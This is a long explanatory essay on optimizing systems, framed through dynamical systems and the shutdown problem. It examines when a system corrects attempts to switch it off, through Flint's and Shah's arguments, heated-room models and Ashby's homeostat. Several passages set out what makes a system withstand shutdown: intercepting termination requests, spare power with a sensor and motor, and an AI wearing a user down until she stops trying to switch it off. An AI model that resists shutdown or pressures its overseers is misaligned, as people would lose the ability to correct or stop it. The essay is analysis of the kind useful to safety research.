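# Shutdown and interruption as perturbations to an optimizing system: when being switched off is something the system corrects

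## Optimizing systems and basins of attraction

*The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system as a physical system that moves toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing toward its full size, and a building crew that finds a wall knocked down overnight rebuilds it. Switching such a system off is also a disturbance. Most machines do nothing to counter it, but some systems act in ways that keep them running. The theory of dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that Flint's definition draws on, provides the terms needed to explain this difference.

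### States, attractors and basins

The *state* of a system is a full description of the system at one moment. A pendulum's state, for example, is the angle of its arm and the speed of its bob. The set of all possible states is the system's *state space*. A rule, such as a law of physics or a line of code, determines how each state leads to the next, and the path the system takes through state space is its *trajectory*.

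A system often reaches the same end state from very different starting states. *Attractors*, an entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, defines an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller region of the same kind. A pendulum with friction comes to rest at its lowest point whatever height it started from, so that state of rest is its attractor. The *basin of attraction* is the set of all states from which the system, left alone, reaches the attractor. If F maps each state to the next, then a state s lies in the basin of A when the sequence s, F(s), F(F(s)) and so on approaches A. A *perturbation* is a change imposed from outside that puts the system in a new state. The system returns to the attractor if the new state is still within the basin, and otherwise goes somewhere else.

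The idea that systems cannot leave attractors is an idealization, since noise can knock a real system out of almost any of them. In *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen therefore uses a degree of attractiveness, the probability that a system enters a region minus the probability that it leaves. He compares such a region to a valley, which is easier to fall into if it is wide and harder to climb out of if it is deep.

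Flint's definition applies this picture to physical systems. The attractor becomes the *target set*, which has to be small compared with the basin. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if it is shoved on the way down. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge puts it in. Daniel Filan had complained that some definitions of optimization would count a bottle cap as an optimizer, since it keeps water in the bottle. Flint replies that the cap's target set is no smaller than its basin, and that a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

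In a review printed beneath *The ground of optimization*, a reader objects that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, because a system still in its basin will by definition reach the target set. The objection is correct, so a system corrects a disturbance exactly when the disturbance leaves it inside the basin.

### The square root of two

Flint's main computational example is a program of a few lines that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a number a small step downhill on a function. The function here is (x² − 2)², which is zero where x² = 2 and positive everywhere else. Its slope is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope from x until the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸ in size. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the second estimate is 1.004. The estimate climbs toward 1.414, and close to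 that value each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error.

Suppose someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the loop is running. The slope at 3 is 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and after about 400 steps the estimate is back within a thousandth of √2. Flint stresses how unusual this is for software. Most programs crash or return a wrong answer if a variable is overwritten while they run, but this one, given time to converge fully, returns the same answer it would have returned without the change.

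If we now write in −1, where the slope is 4, the next estimate is −1.004. The loop works exactly as before, but −1 is in the basin of the function's second zero, −√2, so the program settles at −1.414.

Or kill the process. No further step takes place, and the estimate moves toward neither root.

| Change made while the loop runs | Next estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write 3 | 2.916 | settles at 1.414 |
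| Write −1 | −1.004 | settles at −1.414 |
| Write 20 | −11.84 | settles at −1.414 |
| Write 0 | none | slope is zero, so the loop ends at 0 |
| Write 30 | −77.76 | grows without limit until the program crashes |
| Kill the process | none | no movement |

The starting estimate has to be within a certain range, although Flint says it can be any number. Each step replaces x with x(1.008 − 0.004x²). Once the absolute value of x exceeds about 22.4, every step overshoots zero and lands farther out than the one before, until Python can no longer store the result and stops with an error. The basin therefore has an edge on the number line, and overwriting the estimate with a number beyond that edge crashes the program.

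Writing −1 pushes the system out of its basin if the target set contains only √2, but not if it contains both numbers whose square is two. Flint allows target sets with several members, such as all the shapes that a full-grown tree might have, so whether a disturbance pushes a system out of its basin can depend on how an observer defines the target set. Including both roots makes no difference for the killed process, which reaches neither.

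Whether killing the process is a disturbance depends on what counts as the state. If the state is a point on the number line, killing the process does not disturb it, since x keeps its value. Flint insists on describing such a system physically, by the arrangement of the atoms in the computer, so as not to study only its inert part. Under that description, a kill is a change of state like any other, although one refinement that Flint considers assumes an external power source. *Shutdown* here means ending the operation of the part that does the steering, with no resumption assumed. An *interruption* is temporary, as when the program is suspended for an hour and then continues from its last estimate.

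Mathematically, another system could respond to a kill differently from this program. Its dynamics might return it from a stopped state to a running one, or might make an attempt to stop it less likely to succeed. The second behaviour is *shutdown resistance*, a term that implies no motive. The question is when it arises and what a system must contain to produce it.

### Robustness and duality

Flint grades optimizing systems by their robustness, meaning how many dimensions one can disturb a system along without changing where it ends up, and how large a disturbance it can absorb along each. The square-root program is robust along one dimension, the value of the estimate, and only up to a limit. A self-driving car may cope if someone moves it to a different spot on the road but fail if someone changes a few critical registers in its computer.

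The ball in the valley is robust to changes in its position and speed, but to little else. It would stop rolling if it were a cube, and a barrier across the slope would keep it from reaching the bottom. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If the robot is capable enough, it lifts the ball over the barrier, so the combined system reaches the same target set despite many more disturbances. Gravity alone can't do this, because the ball has to move up before it can get past the barrier. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* treats temporarily moving away from a goal in order to get closer later as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour.

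The robot also brings new weaknesses. A cut wire or one flipped bit in the wrong memory cell can leave it inert. The ball would then still roll down an open valley, but it would stay put behind a barrier. A different small change, reversing a sign in the robot's code, would make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, with its skill at getting around obstacles intact. Flint calls this second weakness retargetability.

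The robot is vulnerable in this way because of *duality*, the extent to which an observer can divide a system into an engine, which does the steering, and an object, which the engine steers. Here the robot is clearly the engine and the ball is the object. Highly dualistic systems tend to be robust to changes in the object and brittle to changes in the engine, and shutdown is a change in the engine. A tree can't be divided this way, because no part of it grows the rest and its DNA is in every cell. If someone cuts it off at the base, it can grow a new trunk. A tree can therefore be felled, but no part of it corresponds to an off switch.

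Flint calls the basin boundary the rim, and says that a system pushed beyond its rim "dies". Dying in this sense differs from being shut down. The robot with the reversed sign has left the old basin, so the original optimizing system is dead, even though the robot's motors are still running.

### An older debate about goals

Philosophers had been working on a similar idea since the 1940s, when the rise of cybernetic systems in industry helped draw attention to goals, according to Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024). Norbert Wiener and others hoped to explain purpose in purely physical terms. Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* calls this programme the systems approach and argues against it. In its usual version, which owes much to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, a goal-directed system shows plasticity, meaning it can reach its goal by different paths or from different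 starting points, and persistence, meaning it adjusts when something threatens to deflect it. Bedau's example is the system that keeps mammals' blood at about 90% water. When the level drifts, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

A marble in a bowl passes the same tests, though nobody thinks it has a goal. Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem, and considers several attempts to solve it by requiring more complexity. Requiring two independent variables still admits a pendulum hung from a rubber band, since temperature changes its length. Requiring two independent restoring forces admits a steel bob swinging above a magnet. But requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the blood.

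Nagel's later reply, the most useful here, is that in a goal-directed system the balance between disturbance and correction must come from the way the system is put together. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed. Bedau answers that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, which can't roll back to the bottom if the bowl's sides are cut off. This objection to Nagel works, and it also shows that in both devices correction depends on a structure that it does not repair.

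Bedau concludes that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour has no value for anything. The same marble and bowl become part of a goal-directed system when they serve as some creature's organ of balance. Flint, by contrast, counts the ball as a weak optimizing system, at the low end of a continuous scale of robustness, but keeps "goal-directed agent" as a narrower class that includes the robot and excludes the tree. The review beneath the essay objects that Flint never explains what sets the narrower class apart, and suggests learning, since an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Bedau's criterion helps less with shutdown than one might expect. A governed steam engine meets it because a steady speed benefits the people who use the engine, but they may benefit just as much from being able to stop it.

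Heylighen's *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023) keeps the systems approach and uses physics to distinguish goal-directed systems from others. It defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. On this account, plasticity, persistence and the other traditional marks of goal-directedness follow from the mathematics, and the system compensates for perturbations automatically as long as it stays within the same basin. A system at equilibrium stays where it is without any input of energy or matter. One that is far from equilibrium holds its state only while energy or matter flows through it, as a flame does. Heylighen excludes the ball at the bottom of the bowl, which is at equilibrium, because its return does not show what people would intuitively see as goal-directedness.

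The appeal to intuition is weak, but the physical distinction matters for shutdown. A resting ball stays at its goal state if everything around it stops, whereas an organism that stops is no longer in its goal state. Heylighen writes in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* that the only true equilibrium for a living thing is death. For systems like this, continued operation is part of being in the target set. But a system can depend on staying in operation without having foresight about it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which builds on Heylighen's account, observes that a system may compensate for perturbations and return to a viable state with no internal capacity to anticipate anything.

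Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) object in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* that the energy criterion excludes systems that should be included, such as patterns in Lenia. Lenia is a grid of cells that all update by one fixed rule, and certain patterns on it keep their shape as they move. It has no variable for energy. The researchers masked parts of the grid so that no information from there entered the update, which can destroy a pattern. They ran four patterns through ten such environments, each from 360 starting directions. Three of the four tended to turn away from the masked regions, although no part of the rule represents danger. The attractor is the pattern's shape, in any position and facing any direction, so a pattern that recovers its shape after a disturbance may end up moving in a new direction.

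Cool and colleagues then placed a small permanent mask at each active cell of each pattern in turn. The masks that caused the sharpest turns were right beside those that were fatal, which suggests that a pattern turns sharply only when it passes close to its basin boundary and comes back. The pattern avoids destruction without predicting it, though a good deal of its success is luck. The researchers note that the turn could just as well have gone toward the mask. The fourth pattern died when it met the masked regions, because its fatal zone runs along most of its front edge and leaves it almost no room to turn.

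## Whether switching off falls inside or outside the basin

The Lenia patterns escape destruction partly by luck. In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives a reason to think that capable AI systems could come to withstand shutdown attempts more reliably than that. He uses Flint's terms and assumes nothing about motives.

### Shah's argument

Shah defines a *task* as an environment together with a set of target states. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for those states. In Flint's valley with a barrier, a capable robot solves the task of getting the ball to the bottom. Its performance depends on how quickly the ball gets there and how robust the combined system is to perturbations. The generality of its intelligence depends on how many tasks it can solve, how varied they are, and how well it performs on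 them. The argument then has three steps:

1. As AI systems become more general, they become robust to more perturbations.
2. An attempt to turn the system off is a perturbation.
3. So these systems may become robust to attempts to turn them off.

Shah also expects people to apply more general systems to more economically useful tasks. They might therefore end up with a strong optimizing system for a task they did not want, and they might not be able to turn it off.

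The first premise is partly true by definition, because Shah's measure of generality includes performance, and performance includes robustness. But a system can become more general by solving more kinds of task without becoming more robust at any of them. If a chess program learns to translate Italian, it becomes more general, but pulling the plug still stops it.

The second premise holds if the person turning the system off is outside the system and the state includes the machinery that does the steering.

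The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the two premises, since a system can withstand more and more perturbations without ever withstanding being switched off. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which applies Flint's ideas to patterns on a grid of cells, uses his count of the dimensions open to perturbation, but it's easy to raise that number without achieving much. Suppose a programmer adds a hundred spare variables to the square-root program and has the loop reset them all to zero at every step. The program is now robust along a hundred more dimensions, but killing the process still ends it. Shah writes only that the perturbations "possibly" include an attempt to turn the AI off.

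### What robustness can and cannot show

In her review of Flint's definition, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called "despite perturbations" redundant. Her point also reveals an ambiguity in Shah's first premise. If "robust" means that a system reaches its target set after any perturbation that leaves it in its basin, then every optimizing system is fully robust, including a marble in a bowl, and none can become more so. If it means that the basin is wide, the premise makes a real claim, but it takes further evidence to show that the basin includes whatever state the off switch produces.

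Past recoveries say little about how a system responds to other perturbations, as the square-root program illustrates. If someone overwrote its estimate with a thousand different numbers between 1 and 15, it would return to √2 every time. An observer could not tell from those recoveries that writing −1 or 30, or killing the process, would end differently.

A good reply to this is that the program can correct things only by following the slope, while a capable robot has some general ability to find a route to the target. If the robot gets a ball past a barrier, out of a ditch and through deep mud, each success is evidence of that ability, not of a separate mechanism for each obstacle. The robot can therefore overcome an obstacle without anyone having listed it in advance. Kosoy's view that learning sets agents apart supports this reply. It's reasonable to expect a general system to cope with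 a new obstacle unless that obstacle differs from the others in some relevant way.

Being switched off differs from meeting a barrier or a ditch, which leaves the robot running while it works on the problem. But engineers have ordinary reasons to make the engine itself robust. Another commenter on the essay points out that a well-built AI should keep working if one of its servers goes down or some of its data becomes corrupted. Flint agrees, and thinks it feasible to build AI systems whose core returns to a stable configuration after damage to its infrastructure. Switching off a server may have the same effect on the rest of the system as a burnt-out power supply. If the system moves its work to another machine in one case, it will do so in the other, unless its designers have given it a way to tell them apart. I think this supports Shah's conclusion better than the general trend does, because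 people want this particular kind of robustness and it covers some ways of switching a machine off.

### Attempts and completed shutdowns

In Shah's example, the perturbation is "we try to turn off the AI". The word "try" matters because the engine is still running during a shutdown attempt. Someone may be walking toward the switch or typing a command, and what the system does in the meantime can affect whether they succeed. Once the shutdown is complete, the engine can't correct anything, and it will run again only if something else restarts it.

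Research on legged robots offers a precise way to describe this difference. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) argue that once a system can choose its actions, the basin it would have without control is no longer the relevant limit. They begin with Tad McGeer's passive walker, a mechanical device that walks downhill without motors or sensors. A strong enough push takes the walker out of its basin of attraction. If designers add a controller, it can stay inactive while the walker is inside the basin and guide the walker back when a push takes it outside.

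Heim and Spröwitz then study a simple model of running, a point mass on a springy leg. The state is the share of the runner's energy stored as height at the top of each hop. If the leg always lands at the same angle, the runner settles into a steady hop only for a narrow range of angles, and only from certain heights. If it starts above an upper limit, each hop takes it farther from the steady hop until it fails. A controller that can change the landing angle at each hop can often recover from states outside that basin.

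The limit is now the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which at least one sequence of actions avoids failure forever. To find it, Heim and Spröwitz laid a grid of 800 by 800 points over all combinations of height and landing angle. They discarded every combination that led directly to failure, then every combination that led to a state with no safe angle left, and repeated this until no more could be discarded. A runner outside the kernel may manage another hop, but it will eventually fail whatever it does.

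The same analysis applies to shutdown if we count the end of the engine's operation as the failure. Early in a shutdown attempt, the engine may still have an action available that would prevent the shutdown. Later, it may still be running but have no such action left. On a Unix computer, for example, a program can intercept an ordinary termination request and carry on running, but it can't intercept a kill signal. Once the engine is off, it can't act at all, and what happens next depends on the rest of the world.

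This also limits what the reply to Kosoy can show. A state is viable if some available action would avoid failure, whether or not the system takes it. A robot may have an arm long enough to block its off switch, but if its program never selects that movement, a person can switch it off without resistance. General ability increases the number of available actions. Whether a system that plans ahead would use one to prevent shutdown depends on how it values a future in which it keeps running.

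The *shutdown problem*, which the philosopher Thornley takes from 2015 work by Soares and colleagues, separates the two stages. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent could meet the first requirement and still fail the second if it always stopped when someone pressed the button but kept the button behind a locked door. Another agent could leave the button alone but keep running when someone pressed it.

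The ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed also matters. Some proposals would give an AI the goal of being shut down, which puts the off state in the target set. For such a system, anything that keeps it running is a disturbance, which it may correct by getting someone to press the button.

An attempt to shut a system down can also fail when nothing in the system responds to it. Kosoy complains that a theory of "optimization risks" that leaves out learning would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI. These are hard to stop. A flash flood is too, because it moves too fast for anyone to react, but it would move just as fast if nobody were trying to stop it. To show that a system corrects for shutdown attempts, one has to show that they fail and also compare what the system does during an attempt with what it does when there is none.

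### A heated room

A heated room is simple enough to calculate exactly. Let x be the temperature of the room in degrees Celsius, and suppose it is 5 °C outside. The temperature changes at the rate

dx/dt = −0.1(x − 5) + p[0.9(20 − x) + 1.5]

where time is in hours and p is 1 when the heater has power and 0 when it doesn't. The first term is the heat that leaks out through the walls. The bracket is what the heater adds. At 20 °C the leak is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 degrees an hour, and the constant 1.5 replaces exactly that. The rest of the bracket adds more heat when the room is too cold and less when it is too warm. (Above about 21.7 °C the bracket is negative, so the device has to be able to cool the room as well.)

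With the power on, the equation simplifies to dx/dt = 20 − x, so the distance from 20 °C shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every hour. Suppose someone opens a window and closes it when the room has cooled to 14 °C. The distance is 6 degrees at that point, 2.2 after an hour, 0.8 after two hours and 0.3 after three.

With the power off, only the leak changes the room's temperature. Starting from 20 °C, the temperature after t hours is 5 + 15e^(−0.1t), which is 10.5 °C after ten hours and 6.4 °C after a day. The room drifts toward 5 °C from any starting temperature, so by Flint's definition it's still a weak optimizing system, much like the ball in the valley, but with a different target.

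Opening the window *displaces the state*. It changes the temperature, x, but not the rule that determines how x changes over time. Switching off the power *changes a parameter* of that rule, so the temperature then evolves differently from the same starting point. A *pause* changes the parameter and later restores it.

| Change to a room at 20 °C | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cold air brings the room to 14 °C | the state | returns to 20 °C |
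| Outside temperature falls to −5 °C | a parameter | settles at 19 °C |
| Someone changes the 20 in the heater's rule to 15 | a parameter | settles at 15.5 °C |
| Someone switches the power off for good | a parameter | drifts to 5 °C |
| Someone switches the power off for an hour | a parameter, then back | dips to 18.6 °C, returns to 20 °C |

The heater offsets most of a change in outside temperature, so a fall of ten degrees outside lowers the temperature inside by only one degree. Changing the number in its rule gives it a new target. In this model, the heated room returns to 20 °C from any temperature, so an experimenter who only warmed and cooled the air would never find the edge of the basin, which lies in the direction of p.

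We can make p part of the state, describing the room by the pair (x, p). Nothing in the equation changes p, so the state space consists of two separate lines. Every state with the power on leads to (20, 1), and every state with the power off leads to (5, 0). Switching off the power moves the room to the other line, out of the basin of (20, 1), and nothing in the system brings it back.

If the heater also has a timer that restores the power one hour after it goes off, the state needs a third number, the time since the power went off. If someone switches off the heater when the room is at 20 °C, the temperature falls to about 18.6 °C before the timer restores the power. An hour later, the room is only half a degree too cold. Every state with the power off now leads back to 20 °C, so the off state is now inside the basin. This is because the timer adds a rule that changes p, not because the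 heater has become better at heating.

The timer needs its own source of energy. If it shares the heater's supply, cutting that supply stops both, and the pause becomes a shutdown. Even if the timer has a separate battery, someone can shut down the heater for good by removing the battery too. The timer widens the basin by turning one way of shutting down the heater into an interruption, but a disturbance that also disables the timer still falls outside it.

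In this model, the system can recover from a pause of any length, because a room at 5 °C warms up again just as a room at 18 °C does. But suppose the room is a greenhouse, the target set requires living plants, and the plants die if the temperature falls below 10 °C. A room that starts at 20 °C takes about 11 hours to get that cold. A timer that ends the pause after ten hours would save the plants. If it were set for twelve, the temperature would recover, but the system couldn't return to the target set because the plants would be dead.

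Whether p is a parameter depends on who or what sets it. The landing angle in Heim and Spröwitz's model of running is a parameter if it stays fixed and an action if a controller chooses it. Similarly, p is a parameter if only a person can change it, and part of the state if a timer changes it by a fixed rule. If the heater had a motor that could push its own switch back on, with a separate power supply, p would be one of its actions.

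The heated room also raises a problem for Flint's second measure of robustness, the size of the disturbance a system can absorb. Cooling all the air in the room by six degrees takes far more energy than moving the heating switch by a centimetre, yet the room corrects the cooling and not the switch. One commenter observes that a tiny perturbation, such as flicking an AI's off switch, can turn a strongly optimizing system into one that doesn't optimize at all. The commenter concludes that you can't usefully measure the size of a perturbation without already knowing which part of the system does the optimizing.

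### Stipulating power or setting a time limit

Flint discusses power sources in *The ground of optimization* because of the second law of thermodynamics. If any of the essay's examples were sealed in a chamber for long enough, its power source would run down, its materials would decay, and eventually only a uniform gas would remain. Flint admits that in this sense there are no optimizing systems. He doesn't find this very worrying, since nobody describing a household heating system adds that it will stop working at the heat death of the universe. Still, he suggests refining the definition either by assuming that each system has an external source of power or by saying that an optimizing system tends toward its target set up to some time T.

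Both are sensible answers to the problem of heat death, but they affect the question of shutdown in different ways.

Assuming external power fixes p at 1. Unplugging is then no longer a possible disturbance, so one cannot ask whether the system corrects it. The heater with a timer and the heater without one become indistinguishable, although only one of them recovers from a power cut. Other kinds of shutdown remain, since someone can still kill a process or cut a wire while the mains supply is working. The assumption also leaves out what some systems do to obtain power. Flint remarks that no machine gathers and uses resources as flexibly as a tree, and a tree searches for light to get its energy.

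Adding a time limit T keeps unplugging on the list of perturbations, but the result depends on T. Suppose the target set contains all temperatures within half a degree of 20 °C, and we check whether the room is in it at time T after someone switches off the heater. One heater has a timer that turns it back on after an hour, and the other stays off. With either heater, the room stays in the target set for the first 20 minutes, so if T is 15 minutes, even a permanent shutdown passes the test. If T is one hour, the room fails in both cases, because both heaters have been off the whole time. The room with the timer gets back within half a degree about two hours after the switch-off, so only a T longer than that shows the difference. If the timer waits ten hours instead, T has to be about 13 hours.

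Some time limit T is hard to avoid. *Defining optimization* says that no accepted formal definition of optimization exists yet, and suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory in systems whose trajectories all eventually spread out across the state space. For shutdown, T should be long enough for a stopped system to restart and recover if it is going to, and short enough that ordinary wear doesn't decide the result. The analyst chooses T, and the system may keep responding to disturbances after that time.

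### Counting the person at the switch

So far, the person who turns off the heater has been outside the system, but Flint's definition doesn't require this. His building crew works in a sealed chamber with food, beds, lighting and a power source, and the crew members are part of the optimizing system along with the bricks. If one of them turns off the cement mixer at the end of the day, that is part of how the house gets built, so it would be odd to call it a perturbation.

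The heated room can include its occupant in the same way. Suppose she switches the heater off at eight every morning when she leaves and on again at six in the evening. If the system is only the room and the heater, an outside disturbance pushes it out of its basin at 20 °C every morning, and another puts it back every evening. If the system also includes the occupant, the switching is not a disturbance. Every day the temperature falls to 10.5 °C by six and returns to within half a degree of 20 °C by about nine. Flint allows a target set to be a repeating loop of states, so this one can include the ten hours a day when the heater is off. A switch that jammed in the *on* position would be a disturbance, and the wider system would tend to correct it because the occupant would call an electrician.

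A reader of Flint's essay makes a similar point about satellites. Air drag slowly pulls a satellite down, and small rockets can push it back up. If the target is the original orbit, the rockets belong to the optimizing system and the drag is a disturbance. The same physical events can also be described with a pile of scrap on the ground as the target, in which case the drag belongs to the system and the rockets are the disturbance.

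Shah's second premise treats an attempt to turn off an AI as a perturbation, which it is if the system consists only of the AI and the things it acts on. If the system also includes the AI's users, and its target set is whatever they are trying to bring about, then turning off the AI may be a step toward that target set. Shah describes a well-aligned AI in this way, as one that combines with its user to form an optimizing system for doing what the user wants.

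Shah also makes a suggestion that would have the opposite result, putting switching off inside the basin, though he probably did not intend this. He notes that his definition of an optimizing AI includes accounting programs, because a program and an accountant together make an optimizing system for correct accounts. To exclude them, he suggests requiring the system to be robust to perturbations in any human behaviour. Taken literally, this includes pressing the off switch, so a program would count as an optimizing AI only if it could withstand a person's attempt to shut it down. Shah offers the suggestion tentatively, and a narrower version could leave out the switch.

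Including the user in the system doesn't by itself make an AI safe to switch off, because the AI can also influence whether the user presses the switch. That influence is then internal to the system rather than a response to something outside it. Flint, replying to Shah, proposes a test that starts with a person pursuing a goal and then adds the AI. If the two are aligned, adding the AI may change how quickly or robustly the system reaches its target set, but not the target set itself. An AI that wears its user down until she gives up on switching it off fails this test, because the system now ends up somewhere she was not heading. An AI that correctly tells her that switching it off now would corrupt her files may pass, although she leaves the switch alone in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what she was trying to achieve before the AI was added.

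## Why a homeostat does not resist being unplugged, and which simple systems do

A thermostat corrects changes in a room's temperature, but it cannot correct a fault in its own wiring. In the 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that can, called the homeostat. If its wiring makes it unstable, it keeps switching to different wiring until it is stable again. The homeostat copes no better than a thermostat with having its power cut, even though that also changes how the machine works. Some much simpler devices cope better than either.

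### Ashby's machine

Ashby built the homeostat at Barnwood House, a mental hospital on the outskirts of Gloucester. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that he thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain yet designed. The machine looked like four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging like a compass needle over each.

Ashby (1952) describes the circuit in *Design for a Brain*. Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough create a voltage gradient, so the voltage the wire picks up depends on where the magnet points. A vacuum tube turns this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's distance from its central position. The current passes through coils in the other three units, and the coils push on those units' magnets. Each magnet therefore moves the others and is moved by them.

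The current to each coil passes through two adjustable components. One sets the direction of the current, and so whether a magnet that turns right pushes the next one right or left. The other sets how hard it pushes. Each unit has four coils, one of which feeds the unit's own output back to it, so the whole four-unit machine has 32 settings. Depending on how these are combined, the magnets either settle at the centre and return there after a push or drive one another farther and farther out.

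A stepping switch on each unit can take over some of the settings. The switch has 25 positions, and Ashby filled them with values from a published table of random numbers. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet has turned about 45° from the centre, its unit's output becomes strong enough to close a relay, and the switch moves to its next position. If the magnet stays beyond that angle, the switch moves again every two or three seconds.

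The British Library (2016) describes the machine slightly differently, saying that it cycles through its settings as long as the electrical output is not zero. But in Ashby's description, a magnet can stand 20° from the centre, with current flowing, without the wiring changing.

Ashby wanted the homeostat to show how an animal can adapt. An animal stays alive only while certain quantities, its *essential variables*, remain within limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one does not affect his survival, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury soon kills him. The angles of the homeostat's magnets represent these variables. Ashby adds that an animal must change its behaviour well before an essential variable reaches its fatal value.

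Ashby calls the machine's main property *ultrastability*. An ordinary stable system has one fixed basin of attraction. If a disturbance leaves the homeostat's magnets heading for the limit, the machine changes its settings, and so its dynamics and its basin, until the new basin contains the magnets' current position. Each new setting is different from the last but not selected as more likely to work, and it lasts if it keeps the magnets within the limit.

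Ashby compares this with an automatic pilot connected to an aircraft's ailerons the wrong way round. It responds to every small roll by rolling the aircraft further, and never corrects the error. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the aircraft.

### The disturbances it corrected

In the simplest experiment, Ashby connected one unit to itself and pushed its magnet aside. The magnet returned to the centre with no change in the wiring. He then reversed the connection between the unit's output and its input. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three new settings failed and the fourth succeeded.

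With two units, Ashby reversed the effect of the first on the second. The switch then reversed the effect of the second on the first, which cancelled out his change. In another test he kept flipping one connection back and forth. The machine rewired itself until it reached a setting that was stable with the connection either way round, and the flips then caused no further rewiring. He also trained one magnet to move in the opposite direction to another. Whenever the two moved in the same direction, he forced a third past its limit, and the training worked after two such punishments.

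Ashby also tried complications that nobody had thought of until the machine was finished. In a system of three units, he joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The system became unstable and rewired itself until it was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again because the new wiring relied on the fibre.

Impressively for a machine of four magnets and some switches, the homeostat corrected changes to its state, changes to its wiring and at least one change that its designer had not foreseen. But in every experiment the power stayed on and the disturbance moved a magnet.

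### Three missing abilities

Ashby says early in the book that he is considering systems with abundant free energy. The homeostat's valves run from two fixed supplies, at 150 and 180 volts, and none of the experiments above varies them. Suppose someone pulls the plug while all four magnets are at rest in the centre.

The machine has no sensor for its power supply, because the switches respond only to the angles of the magnets. Once the current stops, the coils no longer push, and a magnet already at the centre stays there. The unplugged homeostat is as well adapted as the running one by the 45° limit. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes a later summary in which Ashby claims that all isolated systems of this kind move toward equilibria and that these are "exceptionally resistant", but it objects that some systems never settle. Ashby's description does fit an unplugged homeostat, since it is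 at equilibrium and nothing inside it will restart it.

The homeostat might respond to a partial loss of power. The 30-volt difference between the two supplies drives a constant current, and each unit balances its valve against that current. If the higher supply sagged to 170 volts, the current would fall by about a third. The outputs would no longer be zero with the magnets centred, so the magnets might swing out far enough to trigger new wiring, and the machine might find settings that held them steady at the lower voltage. It would then have corrected the effect on its magnets but not the low voltage itself, because its outputs reach only its own coils and switches, and none of the 390,625 combinations connects a magnet to the mains.

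The homeostat also reacts too late to prevent a shutdown. Its coils oppose a push as soon as a magnet moves, but its wiring stays the same until a magnet reaches the limit. The delay does no harm when someone reverses a connection, because the homeostat is still running and can try other settings, but it can't try any once it is unplugged. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, describe this delay as a general shortcoming of negative feedback, which can react only after a perturbation. They name two mechanisms without that drawback. *Buffering* absorbs fluctuations by drawing on stored reserves, and *feedforward* acts before a perturbation can drive the system away from its goal.

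Adding only one of these abilities does not make the homeostat resist being unplugged. Suppose a spare power supply stands next to the homeostat, and an engineer tries several modifications.

| Modification | The supply fades over several minutes | Someone pulls the plug |
|---|---|---|
| A voltage sensor that triggers new wiring | rewires repeatedly, then stops | stops |
| A motor that connects the spare supply when a magnet swings out | connects it only if the fading happens to move a magnet | stops |
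| A limit of 10° instead of 45° | may rewire sooner, then stops | stops |
| A voltage sensor that starts the motor | connects the spare supply and keeps running | stops before the motor can move |
| The same, with enough stored charge to run the motor | keeps running | keeps running |

Adding only the voltage sensor makes the machine worse. No wiring can raise the voltage, so the switches keep stepping and discard settings that were holding the magnets steady. Adding only the motor is no better, because nudging a magnet may start it, but cutting the power while the magnets are at rest does not.

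A sensor and motor can handle a slow loss of power if the sensor responds while there is still enough power to run the motor. A sudden loss leaves no power for the motor, so the machine also needs a reserve supply. With all of these parts, it keeps running when unplugged, without predicting anything. It will still stop if someone disconnects both supplies.

Animals have all of these abilities with their own fuel, and Ashby describes how. If blood glucose drops below about 0.06%, the tissues starve. At about 0.07%, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stored glycogen into glucose. A falling level also stimulates the appetite, so the animal eats. The body therefore senses its supply, can add to it, holds a reserve and starts to act slightly above the harmful level.

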